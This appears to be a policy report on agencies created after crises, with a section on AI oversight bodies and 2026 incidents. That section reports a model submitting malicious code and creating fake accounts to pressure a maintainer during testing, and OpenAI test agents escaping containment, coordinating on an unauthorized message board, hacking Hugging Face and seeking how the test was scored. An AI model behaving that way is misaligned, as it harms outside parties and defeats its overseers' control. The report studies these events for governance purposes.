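In 2010, the National Audit Office estimated the cost of 51 reorganizations at £780 million. The bodies reported £550 million of this in past and expected costs. Many had listed activities without giving a cost, so the auditors used the costs of similar reorganizations to estimate the other £230 million. Staff accounted for 41 percent of the total, mostly through redundancy payments and raises to bring employees of merged bodies onto the same pay. Computer systems cost £153 million and property £116 million.

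Complex mergers typically cost more than £25 million each, well above the average. The National Audit Office's total excludes 42 mostly smaller reorganizations and the cost of slower work while new bodies became established. A third of the bodies reported a temporary fall in productivity, and three-fifths reported a fall in morale.

The Institute for Government's assumption about lost productivity, a fifth less work from a fifth of the staff for ten months, can be written as a share of the yearly pay bill:

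**0.20 × 0.20 × 10/12 = 3.3 percent**

Aligning staff pay can cost much more than setting up a new department. *IfG reveals £15m cost of setting up new departments* (Johnstone, 2019) reports that creating the Department for Work and Pensions in 2001 cost about £173 million, of which £140 million went on aligning two pay scales, £24 million was lost productivity and £9 million was setup costs.

Applying the same formula to UKHSA's 2024–25 pay bill gives a productivity loss of about £14 million. Adding £25 million for a complex merger brings the transition cost to roughly £40 million, or 2 percent of the agency's 2024–25 spending. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different years and UKHSA's creation involved an unusually difficult merger.

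The formula also misses what was probably the largest cost, the loss of senior managers' time. It assumes that staff lost an average of 4 percent of their time during the ten months, but PHE's senior managers reportedly lost 20 percent of theirs. It values that time at their salaries, although their time was worth far more than usual during the epidemic.

Official forecasts of reorganization costs are also often too low. When the government set out to abolish 262 public bodies after 2010, it expected the transition to cost £425 million, but auditors thought the cost could reach £830 million (Johnstone, 2012, *Whitehall underestimates costs of scrapping quangos, says NAO*). Reorganizations can still save more than they cost. From 2005 the health department spent £61 million on cutting and merging its agencies and was on course to save £255 million by 2008–09.

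In 2010 the National Audit Office proposed a way to get some of the benefits of a new department sooner and at less cost. Most staff would stay in their existing organizations for two years but report to new leaders, and the government would then decide whether a full merger was worthwhile. Hancock took the first step in August 2020 by putting PHE, NHS Test and Trace and the Joint Biosecurity Centre under one leadership team. If he had stopped there for two years, the government would have decided on a merger after mass testing ended, when PHE's managers had more time and there was much less of NHS Test and Trace to absorb.

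## Government bodies set up for AI since 2023

Governments began setting up bodies for AI in 2023, before any AI disaster and mostly without merging older agencies. Britain and the United States founded institutes to test AI models, and the European Union created an office to enforce its AI law. In 2026 a model with strong hacking skills, and then a break-in by AI agents, led the US government to take a series of hurried measures. Many of these measures are only months old, so it is possible to judge what they have produced but rarely what effects they have had.

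### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's institute began as a taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with £100 million of funding. That November, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

By May 2024 the institute had some 30 technical staff and had published its first test results, on five unnamed models. According to DSIT, the science ministry that runs it, the institute has since grown to more than 100 technical staff and tested over 30 models. It could grow quickly partly because it needed only dozens of specialists, whereas the Transportation Security Administration needed tens of thousands of screeners. Its budget was £66 million in 2025–26, and DSIT plans £60 million for each year after that through 2029–30. If prices rise by 2 percent a year, the 2029–30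 budget will be worth £55 million in 2025–26 prices.

The models are improving much faster than that budget. The institute's hardest cyber test is a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. On December 1, 2026, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into it without human help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The conditions favored the attacker, because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Still, no model had beaten the institute's smaller, weakly defended network until April.

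Testing can also cause incidents. In July 2026 the institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cyber test with internet access on and some safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted, and in October it published an investigation.

The AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organization, and it is not a regulator. It tests models under agreements with their developers. It cannot demand access to a model, order a company to fix a fault or stop a release. A developer that disliked its findings could stop cooperating, though it would lose expert testing and look as if it were hiding something.

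The number of models tested shows how much work the institute has done, but nobody yet knows how many attacks or accidents the tests have prevented. A public record of the faults that companies fixed before release because the institute found them would be better evidence.

### The US testing center

The US AI Safety Institute also dates from November 2023. The Biden administration put it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new mandate to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and to resist foreign rules that burdened American companies. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale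 publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, had advised the government to make CAISI its lead agency for AI risks and to fund it accordingly.

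In June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year for it. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody could yet say how much CAISI needed (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

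The center has also struggled to keep a director. The administration hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

CAISI has still produced some useful work. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have volunteered their models for testing before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with the center and that could serve either good or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 leading models and found that they usually answered even when they recognized that a question might be dangerous. Scale and the center began their partnership in February 2025, so their first benchmark took 20 months.

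The center has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. ABC News also reported that officials had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could soften findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Neither prediction can be checked while the reports remain unpublished.

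### The EU AI Office

The European Commission set up its AI Office in early 2024 to oversee the general-purpose models covered by the EU's AI Act. The Commission proposed the act in 2021, so Europe had a law in place before the incidents of 2026. The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

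The office's first moves have been cautious. Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents had gotten out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had asked the two companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations, possibly that month.

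Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the EU has strong powers over models on the market but little control over the stage at which these agents escaped.

### Early access and export controls

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave selected companies early access. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that several of these companies warned it could undermine the security of critical infrastructure. President Trump was due to sign an executive order in response on May 21 but rejected the draft hours beforehand. The lobbying firm BGR reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that his former AI adviser David Sacks had raised concerns.

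Trump signed a weaker version on June 2. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave existing agencies 60 days to do two things:

- **Set a threshold.** The agencies would build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
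- **Design a voluntary framework.** Developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

The order expressly ruled out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement. It did not mention CAISI, although CAISI had more experience testing AI models than most agencies. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, had only a consulting role.

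Ten days later the Commerce Department used a much blunter tool, placing export controls on Mythos 5 and on Fable 5, a public version with more safeguards. It feared that hostile users could get around those safeguards. Export controls can also cover a "deemed export", in which a company shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States. The ban therefore applied to foreigners everywhere, including those employed by Anthropic, and the company suspended access for everyone.

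In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It withdrew the controls on June 30, after 18 days. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to future models and to work with other companies on a common scale for rating security flaws, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

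Fable also returned with a new filter, which blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extremely strong. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but if the old safeguards were already that strong, the shutdown may have improved security less than the terms of the return suggest.

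OpenAI was affected too. On June 26 it limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites a July 8 Axios report that the administration had approved a broad launch. The agencies finished the voluntary framework in August, roughly on time, but the White House did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) points out that the public does not know which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction could affect the British institute, which depends on access to American models.

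### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on July 21, and CNAS called it the first publicly known incident of its kind. In August, the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

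The June measures were a poor match for this danger because they concerned what outsiders might do with a model, while the agents escaped during a company's own testing. Leicht and Phillips-Robins similarly argued, the day after OpenAI's disclosure, that a policy focused on releases overlooks risks from the models that companies use internally.

### The September accord and the task force

On September 29 Trump announced an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. He called for "tremendous self-policing", and the companies made four commitments without dates. On October 4 he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. As chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, Clayton had replaced the entire audit oversight board in 2017.

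Trump's AI task force includes the vice president and the secretaries of defense and the Treasury (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Its members report to the president and the White House chief of staff (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead*, 2026). Their job is to describe AI's risks and opportunities and to decide what the federal government should be responsible for.

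The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and must report within 120 days, by around February 12, 2027. It also asked the president's science advisers to study three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and the control of models (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

On December 3 the task force and the companies finally agreed on dates. Each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance. The controls include checks that models do not enter computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external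 auditor*. This comes closer than the June order to addressing the problem that the break-in exposed.

The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Each company will choose its own auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest as in corporate financial audits, but no public board will inspect these auditors. Because the standards are internal, the six companies may adopt six different minimums. The standards are due about two weeks before the task force reports, so the companies will set them before the government has finished deciding which risks matter.

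The companies could meet every deadline without making their models safer. It will take longer to learn whether auditors get full access, whether they find serious faults, and whether a company will delay a profitable model because of the auditors' findings.

### Old powers and new arrangements

The American measures relied heavily on powers and people that the government already had.

| Measure in 2026 | Existing law or staff | New element |
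|---|---|---|
| June order | The National Security Agency and other agencies | A classified hacking test and voluntary early access |
| June export controls | Export control law and Commerce Department staff | A new use of the law, but no new body |
| September accord | None | Voluntary promises by six companies |
| October task force | Senior officials with other full-time jobs | A coordinating group and a report |
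| December deadlines | None | Company safety teams, outside auditors and board reviews |

None of these measures created an agency with its own budget, permanent staff and legal powers. The task force most resembles the White House office that coordinated homeland security after September 11, before Congress created the Department of Homeland Security. The measures avoided the disruption of a merger and let officials act within days. But another president could drop most of them just as quickly, and the companies' promises are not legally binding.

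### Critics and defenders of the improvised approach

The most serious complaint is that the government now licenses AI models without a law authorizing this. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that after the export controls no company could treat a government request as voluntary. It fears that a president could favor friendly companies or secretly demand changes to what models say, but concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The events of June and July support the complaint for Anthropic and OpenAI. How the system has worked since August is harder to judge because the framework is secret.

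Others object to how officials made their decisions. In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) criticizes the June order for relying on broad executive discretion and avoiding ordinary rulemaking. PYMNTS quoted Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blaming a lack of preparation and expert hiring for what he called an "almost vibes-based system" of approvals. CAISI's small budget and changes of director lend his criticism some support.

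The administration blamed Anthropic for the export controls. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had responded badly to the flaws in Fable 5 and lost the government's trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding but agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law (*Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026)). The two sides therefore disagreed more about how the government had used its power than about whether it should have such a power.

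The voluntary measures also have defenders. BGR considers the framework a workable starting point, and Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the June order created the basic structure of a good system but should have made it mandatory. Clayton has promised to assess the risks while preventing overregulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

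A shortage of time is a better argument for improvising. Leicht and Phillips-Robins, who criticize the administration's methods, thought in July that Congress was unlikely to pass a major AI law in 2026. The realistic alternative to the June measures may therefore have been no action, rather than a carefully designed agency. But a shortage of time does not explain why the framework stayed secret after officials finished it.

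Leicht and Phillips-Robins also warn that unpredictable crackdowns could discourage companies from reporting dangers. An executive who watched Anthropic lose access to its own product for 18 days might hesitate to tell officials about an alarming test result. OpenAI did disclose the Hugging Face break-in three weeks after the controls ended, which is some evidence against this fear. But that attack had an outside victim, so OpenAI might have had trouble keeping it secret. A dangerous result that never left a company's own computers would be much easier to hide.

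## What separates the agencies that worked from those that did not

Eleven of the post-crisis agencies examined so far grew out of seven shocks. In the first table, an agency counts as operating from when it opened or when it began its main work, whichever came later. The start date is therefore the month federal screeners covered every airport for the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), and the month it first designated a company for the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC).

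| Agency | Trigger | Months to legal creation | Months to operation | Way of building | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Homeland Security | September 11 attacks, 2001 | 14 | 18 | Merger of 22 agencies | Counter terrorism, plus the agencies' older tasks |
| TSA | September 11 attacks, 2001 | 2 | 14 | New agency | Screen passengers and bags |
| Treasury rescue office | Financial crash, September 2008 | Under 1 | Under 1 | New office in an old department | Support banks |
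| FSOC | Financial crash, September 2008 | 22 | 58 | Council of existing regulators | Find threats to the financial system |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Financial crash, September 2008 | 22 | 34 | New agency with powers from seven others | Protect borrowers |
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | Enron bankruptcy, December 2001 | 8 | 18 | New regulator | Inspect auditors |
| Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement | Deepwater Horizon, April 2010 | 1 | 17 | Split of an old agency | Police offshore drilling |
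| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Three Mile Island, March 1979 | 9 (no law needed) | 9 | Industry body | Evaluate nuclear plants |
| ARPA | Sputnik, October 1957 | 4 | 4 | New agency | Direct military space projects |
| NASA | Sputnik, October 1957 | 10 | 12 | Enlarged old agency | Run civilian spaceflight |
| UK Health Security Agency | COVID-19 lockdown, March 2020 | 13 | 18 | Merger | Protect against epidemics |

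The second table gives the most informative measure of each agency's results.

| Agency | Best outcome measure | Result | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Homeland Security | Disaster response and older tasks | Failed in Hurricane Katrina; Coast Guard's older work recovered by 2011 | Operating; bill to break it up |
| TSA | Covert tests | Missed 67 of 70 items in 2015 | Operating |
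| Treasury rescue office | Bank stability and final cost | Helped calm the crisis; lost 7% of the money | Rescue largely complete |
| FSOC | Risky companies placed under supervision | Four, none since 2014 | Operating; no company designated |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Relief for consumers | About $20 billion by its own count | Largely inoperable |
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | Investors' trust in profit figures | Share prices reacted nearly a fifth more | Operating with a smaller budget |
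| Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement | Losses of well control | About as many in 2013–14 as before 2010 | Merged away in July |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Unplanned reactor shutdowns | From about seven a year per reactor to none at most reactors | Operating |
| ARPA | Useful inventions | A few very valuable ones, many failures | Operating as DARPA |
| NASA | Successful missions | Late into orbit, but no astronaut died in Project Mercury | Operating |
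| UK Health Security Agency | Outbreak response and accounts | Kept testing running during Omicron; two years of accounts the auditor could not judge | Operating |

### Speed

Speed does not separate the successes from the failures. The Department of Homeland Security, the audit board, the offshore safety bureau and the UK Health Security Agency all started operating 17 or 18 months after the crises that prompted them. Of the four, the audit board has by far the best evidence that it improved what it was meant to improve.

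Six agencies have the better records: the rescue office, the audit board, the nuclear institute, ARPA, NASA and, for its first decade, the consumer bureau. Their median time was 8.5 months to legal creation and 10.5 months to operation, compared with 13 and 18 months for the other five agencies. So the better agencies were, if anything, created faster. This doesn't show haste helps, because a small office with a simple task can open quickly and is also easier to run well.

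Haste did cause some mistakes, such as TSA's runaway recruitment contract and the audit board's poorly vetted first chair. But the audit board recovered within months, and TSA's worst test results came more than a decade after the hiring rush.

### NASA and Homeland Security

NASA and the Department of Homeland Security both inherited experienced staff, so that alone cannot explain why NASA did better. NASA absorbed its teams gradually and let them keep doing work they already knew. The department took on most of its agencies at once, and many of them had to add counterterrorism to their existing work.

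The audit board is the opposite kind of exception, because it inherited no inspectors and began with a team of 20. The offshore safety bureau inherited many inspectors, but also their outdated procedures for investigating accidents. Inherited expertise seems to help mainly when a team arrives intact and its new work is similar to its old work. The Coast Guard's performance after Hurricane Katrina fits this pattern, as does FEMA's failure after it lost senior staff and part of its job.

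NASA also had a clearer task than the department. But TSA has one of the clearest tasks in the table, and its screeners still missed most of the test items. The offshore safety bureau had safety as its main task from 2011 but took a decade to become reasonably well managed. ARPA did some of its best work after it lost its original task. A clear task probably helps a new agency choose staff and set priorities, but it doesn't guarantee good performance.

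### The audit board and the stability council

How much legal power an agency has matters less than whether it can use that power alone. The audit board and FSOC both oversee powerful financial companies that can afford good lawyers. FSOC has the greater power on paper, because it can put a giant insurer under the Federal Reserve's supervision. But doing so takes seven votes when all ten voting seats are filled, and most of the voters run agencies with interests of their own. The audit board has its own inspectors and can send them to a firm without asking another regulator.

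The two bodies also differ in how quickly they learn about their mistakes. An audit inspector can find a fault and get the firm's response within the same inspection. FSOC may not discover that it overlooked a dangerous company until the next crisis. If no crisis comes, it cannot easily tell whether it judged the risks correctly or was just lucky.

TSA does not fit this explanation. Covert tests gave it quick and alarming feedback, yet it was slow to fix the weaknesses its own inspectors found. The difference may lie in the consequences of ignoring bad results. NASA could not hide a rocket that exploded, and the audit regulator publishes its criticism of a firm's quality controls if the firm does not fix them within a year. TSA's test results were secret, so unless someone leaked them, its managers could put off fixes with little public pressure.

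Secure funding partly explains which agencies survived, but it explains less about how well they performed. The audit board and the consumer bureau both had funding that did not depend on yearly votes in Congress, and both had good early records. But the Office of Financial Research, which supplies FSOC with data, is also funded by fees and did not adopt a rule on its largest data gap until 2024. NASA succeeded on yearly appropriations. Secure funding also did not stop Congress from cutting the cap on the consumer bureau's funding by almost half.

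### The nuclear institute and the offshore bureaus

The offshore safety bureau did less well than the nuclear institute, even though it had more formal power. The bureau could fine a company or stop its work, while the institute could not close a plant. But the institute could rely on pressure from other utilities, backed by a regulator that could close plants.

Drilling in the Gulf resumed within a year of Deepwater Horizon, so oil companies had less reason than nuclear utilities to fear that one more accident would shut down their whole industry. But an industry's stake in safety is not enough to ensure it, as the corroded reactor lid found at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in 2002 showed. An agency can also make progress without the industry's full cooperation. The audit board improved audits even though the large firms often resisted it and KPMG staff obtained its confidential lists of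 audits to be inspected.

Age explains part of the contrast. The nuclear institute's record was mixed after its first ten years, and the offshore bureau was about that age when it met the Government Accountability Office's criteria for fixing its management. The institute has had more than three decades since then, but the bureau had only five more years before the merger. The institute also had more events to learn from, because reactor shutdowns were common and large blowouts are rare.

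Of the explanations tested here, quick feedback that managers cannot ignore has the fewest exceptions. One exception is ARPA's long-range research, where years could pass before anyone knew whether a project was useful.

### Are laws made in a crisis worse?

The Yale law professor Roberta Romano makes the best-known case against hurried financial laws in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*. She argues that after a crash, legislators who want to be reelected must act before anyone understands the causes, so they turn to ready-made proposals, much as Kingdon described. The resulting law is hard to correct because the American system gives opponents of any change many chances to block it.

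Romano's main example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which also created the audit board. Congress copied the act's rule on companies' internal financial controls from a 1991 banking law without analyzing whether it suited public companies of every size. It took eight years to exempt the smallest companies from the rule's most expensive part, an auditor's report on those controls. In an earlier article, *Quack Corporate Governance*, Romano (2005) also objected to the act's requirement for independent audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's audit. None of the four existing studies had found that such committees improved a company's performance. In *Regulation and Sarbanes-Oxley*, the economist Oliver Hart (2009) similarly considered the act a response to public demand for action rather than an application of sound principles.

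In *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, Romano (2024) later tested whether crisis laws differ from others, using 25 important banking laws from a government list covering 1927 to 2010. Ten had passed during a banking crisis or within two years of its end. By her dates, such periods made up 21 of the 84 years, so important laws passed about twice as often in them as at other times.

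Romano then counted words that restrict what banks may do, such as "shall" and "prohibited", and conditional words such as "unless", which make a law more complex:

| Average per law | Crisis laws | Other laws |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictive words | 1,220 | 339 |
| Conditional words | 612 | 218 |

The differences are statistically significant, but one very long law can distort an average of ten. The Dodd-Frank Act is 848 pages long, while the Banking Act of 1933, another crisis law, has 37. Word counts also measure the amount of regulation in a law rather than its quality. Romano acknowledges that the findings do not show that the additional regulation was unwise.

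John Coates, a Harvard law professor, defended Sarbanes-Oxley before a House subcommittee in *Testimony of John C. Coates IV* (2025). He argued that the act mostly requires companies to disclose information and lets them keep weak controls if they tell investors. Corrections to published accounts rose at first, as auditors found more errors, and then fell. Inflation-adjusted compliance costs also began to fall once the audit board allowed cheaper methods in 2007. In a 2005 survey, 83 percent of finance chiefs at large companies said the act had increased investors' confidence, but only 33 percent said it had reduced fraud.

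Some of this evidence is weak. Coates points out that 2021 was a record year for companies going public, but one boom cannot show how many would have done so without the act. He had also been general counsel of the Securities and Exchange Commission and had advised the audit board. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), an earlier review of 120 papers, is more cautious. It found that the act's direct costs were substantial and fell disproportionately on smaller companies. It also concluded that it was not yet feasible to quantify the costs and benefits of financial regulation reliably.

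Romano and Coates disagree partly about the 2007 change. Coates thinks it shows that a regulator can repair a hurried law. Romano, replying to a similar argument from the law professor John Coffee, says the regulators acted largely because Congress had intervened or threatened to. Their arguments also concern different parts of the act. Romano's strongest criticisms are of its rules for company boards and internal controls, while the best evidence in its favor concerns audit inspections. A hurried law can contain poorly chosen rules and still create a well-designed agency.

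### Expiry dates

Romano proposes that crisis laws expire after five or six years unless Congress renews them. An independent panel would review each law against criteria written into the law itself, and Congress would have to vote on the panel's recommendation. Romano and Levin (2021), in *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy*, argue for a similar approach on the grounds that legislators know little when they act and financial markets keep changing.

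In the late 1970s, 35 American states passed laws to review their agencies in this way. According to Romano, the reviews led to improvements and closed some agencies, but no major ones. Congress gave the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, founded in 1974, an expiry date and has kept renewing the commission.

Coffee objects that banks would dominate the reviews once the public lost interest. Romano answers that unions, pension funds and other organized groups would oppose the banks, and that a public review is harder to capture than quiet negotiations with a regulator.

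An expiry date makes an agency easier to end, because its supporters must win a vote to renew it instead of its opponents having to win one to abolish it. In 2025 the House voted to abolish the audit board, but the board survived because the Senate removed the provision. If the board's legal authority had been due to expire that year, the same disagreement could have ended it. An expiry date is safer when a replacement is already being prepared, as with ARPA's one-year authority over space projects.

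### Responses to crises in other countries

The United States and other countries have long regulated in response to crises. *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen 2014) traces the practice back to nineteenth-century mining accidents, railroad crashes and cholera outbreaks. *Policy Shock*, a later book that Balleisen worked on with colleagues, combines essays on how people and governments respond to crises with case studies of oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in industrialized democracies.

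The book finds that governments respond to crises in widely different ways. Some make cosmetic changes to hide inaction, while others tighten standards, require more openness, change companies' incentives or reorganize agencies. *Recalibrating risk*, the concluding chapter (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), calls its examples only "arguably" crisis-driven, since a government may have been planning a reform before the disaster. If crises produce such different responses, we can infer little about an agency's quality from the fact that it was created after one.

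### Repeated reorganization

Reorganizing an agency can do more harm if it has recently gone through other changes. *Repetitive reform*, by Wynen, Verhoest and colleagues, summarizes a study of 34 public bodies in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. The researchers compared each body's history of mergers, splits and other structural changes with its staff's absences from 2012 to 2016. Absences rose significantly after large changes in quick succession.

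One explanation is that people who feel threatened by a reorganization avoid risks, while worried managers centralize decisions and add rules. These effects usually fade, but another reorganization can begin before staff have recovered. Related studies using Norwegian and Australian data found less support for new ideas and more reluctance to speak up about controversial issues.

In *Legacies of the past*, Kleizen (2020) found that repeatedly reorganized bodies also felt less autonomous and paid more attention to signals from politicians. This could be especially damaging for a regulator, which may need to give ministers unwelcome news or resist pressure to go easy on an industry.

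The pattern fits several agencies in the table. American offshore safety staff went through two reorganizations in 2010 and 2011 and a third in 2026. English health protection staff moved into Public Health England in 2013 and out of it in 2021. But the nuclear institute and the audit board have kept their basic structures. Governments are more likely to reorganize agencies that are already in trouble, so the trouble may have caused some of these reorganizations.

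### Agencies founded without haste

No large study seems to have compared agencies created in haste with similar ones that governments planned slowly. The available evidence does not suggest that slower planning reliably produces better results.

The Federal Security Agency of 1939 is the closest counterpart to the Department of Homeland Security. According to Cuéllar's *“Securing” the Nation*, President Franklin Roosevelt had wanted to reorganize the government for more than two years before he created the agency. It began with about half a dozen bureaus for health, education and economic security. By 1943 it had well over a dozen bureaus and other organizations, which did everything from paying social security to secret research on biological weapons. It became a cabinet department in 1953.

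Cuéllar argues that the merger strengthened presidential control and political support for the agency's programs, which counts against the theory that politicians usually design agencies to fail. The agency's growth shows that a broad merger can last, but not that the merged bureaus worked better together than they would have separately.

The Basel II agreement on international banking, though a set of rules rather than an agency, is a clearer example of experts making a serious mistake despite having plenty of time. Central bankers and regulators began work on it in 1998 and approved it in 2004, under little pressure from the press. It let banks use their own risk ratings to calculate how much capital they needed. Romano argues that the Basel rules contributed to the 2008 crisis by encouraging banks around the world to hold mortgage-related assets.

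The National Audit Office's review of British reorganizations is the most systematic evidence. It found that no department could show that the benefits exceeded the costs. Few of the reorganizations followed a disaster, but many were hurried for political reasons, so they do not show what careful planning could achieve.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is a more encouraging example because it already existed when the WannaCry attack struck in 2017. Chatham House reports that the centre, though new, was able to coordinate the response because of its technical credibility. Some hospital trusts still shut down their computers because they had not received central advice early enough.

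### What eleven cases can support

Eleven cases are too few to test seven explanations properly. If the factor behind each explanation is simply present or absent, there are 128 possible combinations, and eleven agencies can cover at most eleven. The cases are also not fully independent, since three of the agencies were created in response to the 2008 crash and TSA is part of the Department of Homeland Security. Several advantages also tend to occur together. NASA had experienced teams, a visible goal, rapid feedback and a growing budget, so its success cannot show which mattered most.

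The sample is less representative because it favors famous agencies. People remember NASA for reaching the Moon and FEMA for failing in New Orleans, but few historians study an agency that did an adequate job for thirty years. Ten of the eleven agencies are also American, and the American system of divided powers may make hastily designed agencies unusually hard to fix. Hindsight can also bias the comparison, because an agency's task tends to look clearer once the agency has succeeded.

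The table also leaves out crises after which existing agencies, rather than new ones, took action. Two of the clearest safety gains, stronger cockpit doors and stress tests for banks, came from regulators that were decades old. According to Chatham House, governments agreed on nuclear safety conventions after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already gave them a place to negotiate.

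A better study would start with a list of serious disasters in several countries, including those after which governments created no new agency. Researchers would then judge each responsible agency, old or new, after ten years, without knowing how quickly its founders had acted.

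## Whether agencies built after an AI warning would be effective

People who study AI policy disagree about whether a warning shot would lead to good institutions. Pessimists expect hasty, poorly considered laws, agencies that mature only after the technology has changed, or no lasting reaction. Optimists reply that strong institutions become politically possible only after a crisis. The AI incidents of 2026 are an early test of both views.

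### Would governments act on a warning?

Helen Toner directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. She told a Senate subcommittee in 2024 that a "wait and see" approach was "totally inadequate", and asked Congress to prepare oversight that it could expand later, perhaps quickly (Toner 2024, *Written testimony of Helen Toner*). In August 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, she said many AI safety specialists and officials feared that politicians would act only after a disaster like Chernobyl. She hoped that incidents in which nobody got hurt would be enough to make them act (Grabien, *Fmr. OpenAI Member Helen Toner on AI Regulation from Congress*).

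Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, is less hopeful. Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, gives several reasons why a warning might not produce a usable policy window:

- Near misses rarely make national headlines, so they change little.
- Investigators may recognize AI's part in a disaster too late. An AI-assisted cyberattack could look like the work of skilled humans, and tracing a pandemic to its source can take years.
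- The wrong problem may get the attention. If a fake video caused a stock market panic, politicians might regulate fake videos and ignore larger dangers.
- The first shock may count most, because politicians take positions that they later defend. Leicht compares this to the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built against Germany in the 1930s and that the German army went around in 1940.

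The first reason looks too pessimistic after 2026. The Hugging Face break-in caused no serious harm, yet members of Congress responded with a bill, and the White House later obtained promises from six companies. But those promises were voluntary, so a near miss may prompt governments to act without prompting them to take politically difficult steps.

The second worry has held up better. OpenAI took several days to realize that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face hack, according to Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*. Toner (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, points out that the public learned of the attack only because both companies chose to disclose it. If criminals had used a stolen model, investigators might not have known for months that AI was involved.

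The evidence on the last two reasons is mixed. The June executive order did not cover testing inside companies, where the next incident happened. But it did not prevent a second response, and the December commitments come closer to covering that danger.

### Chatham House's case for using a crisis

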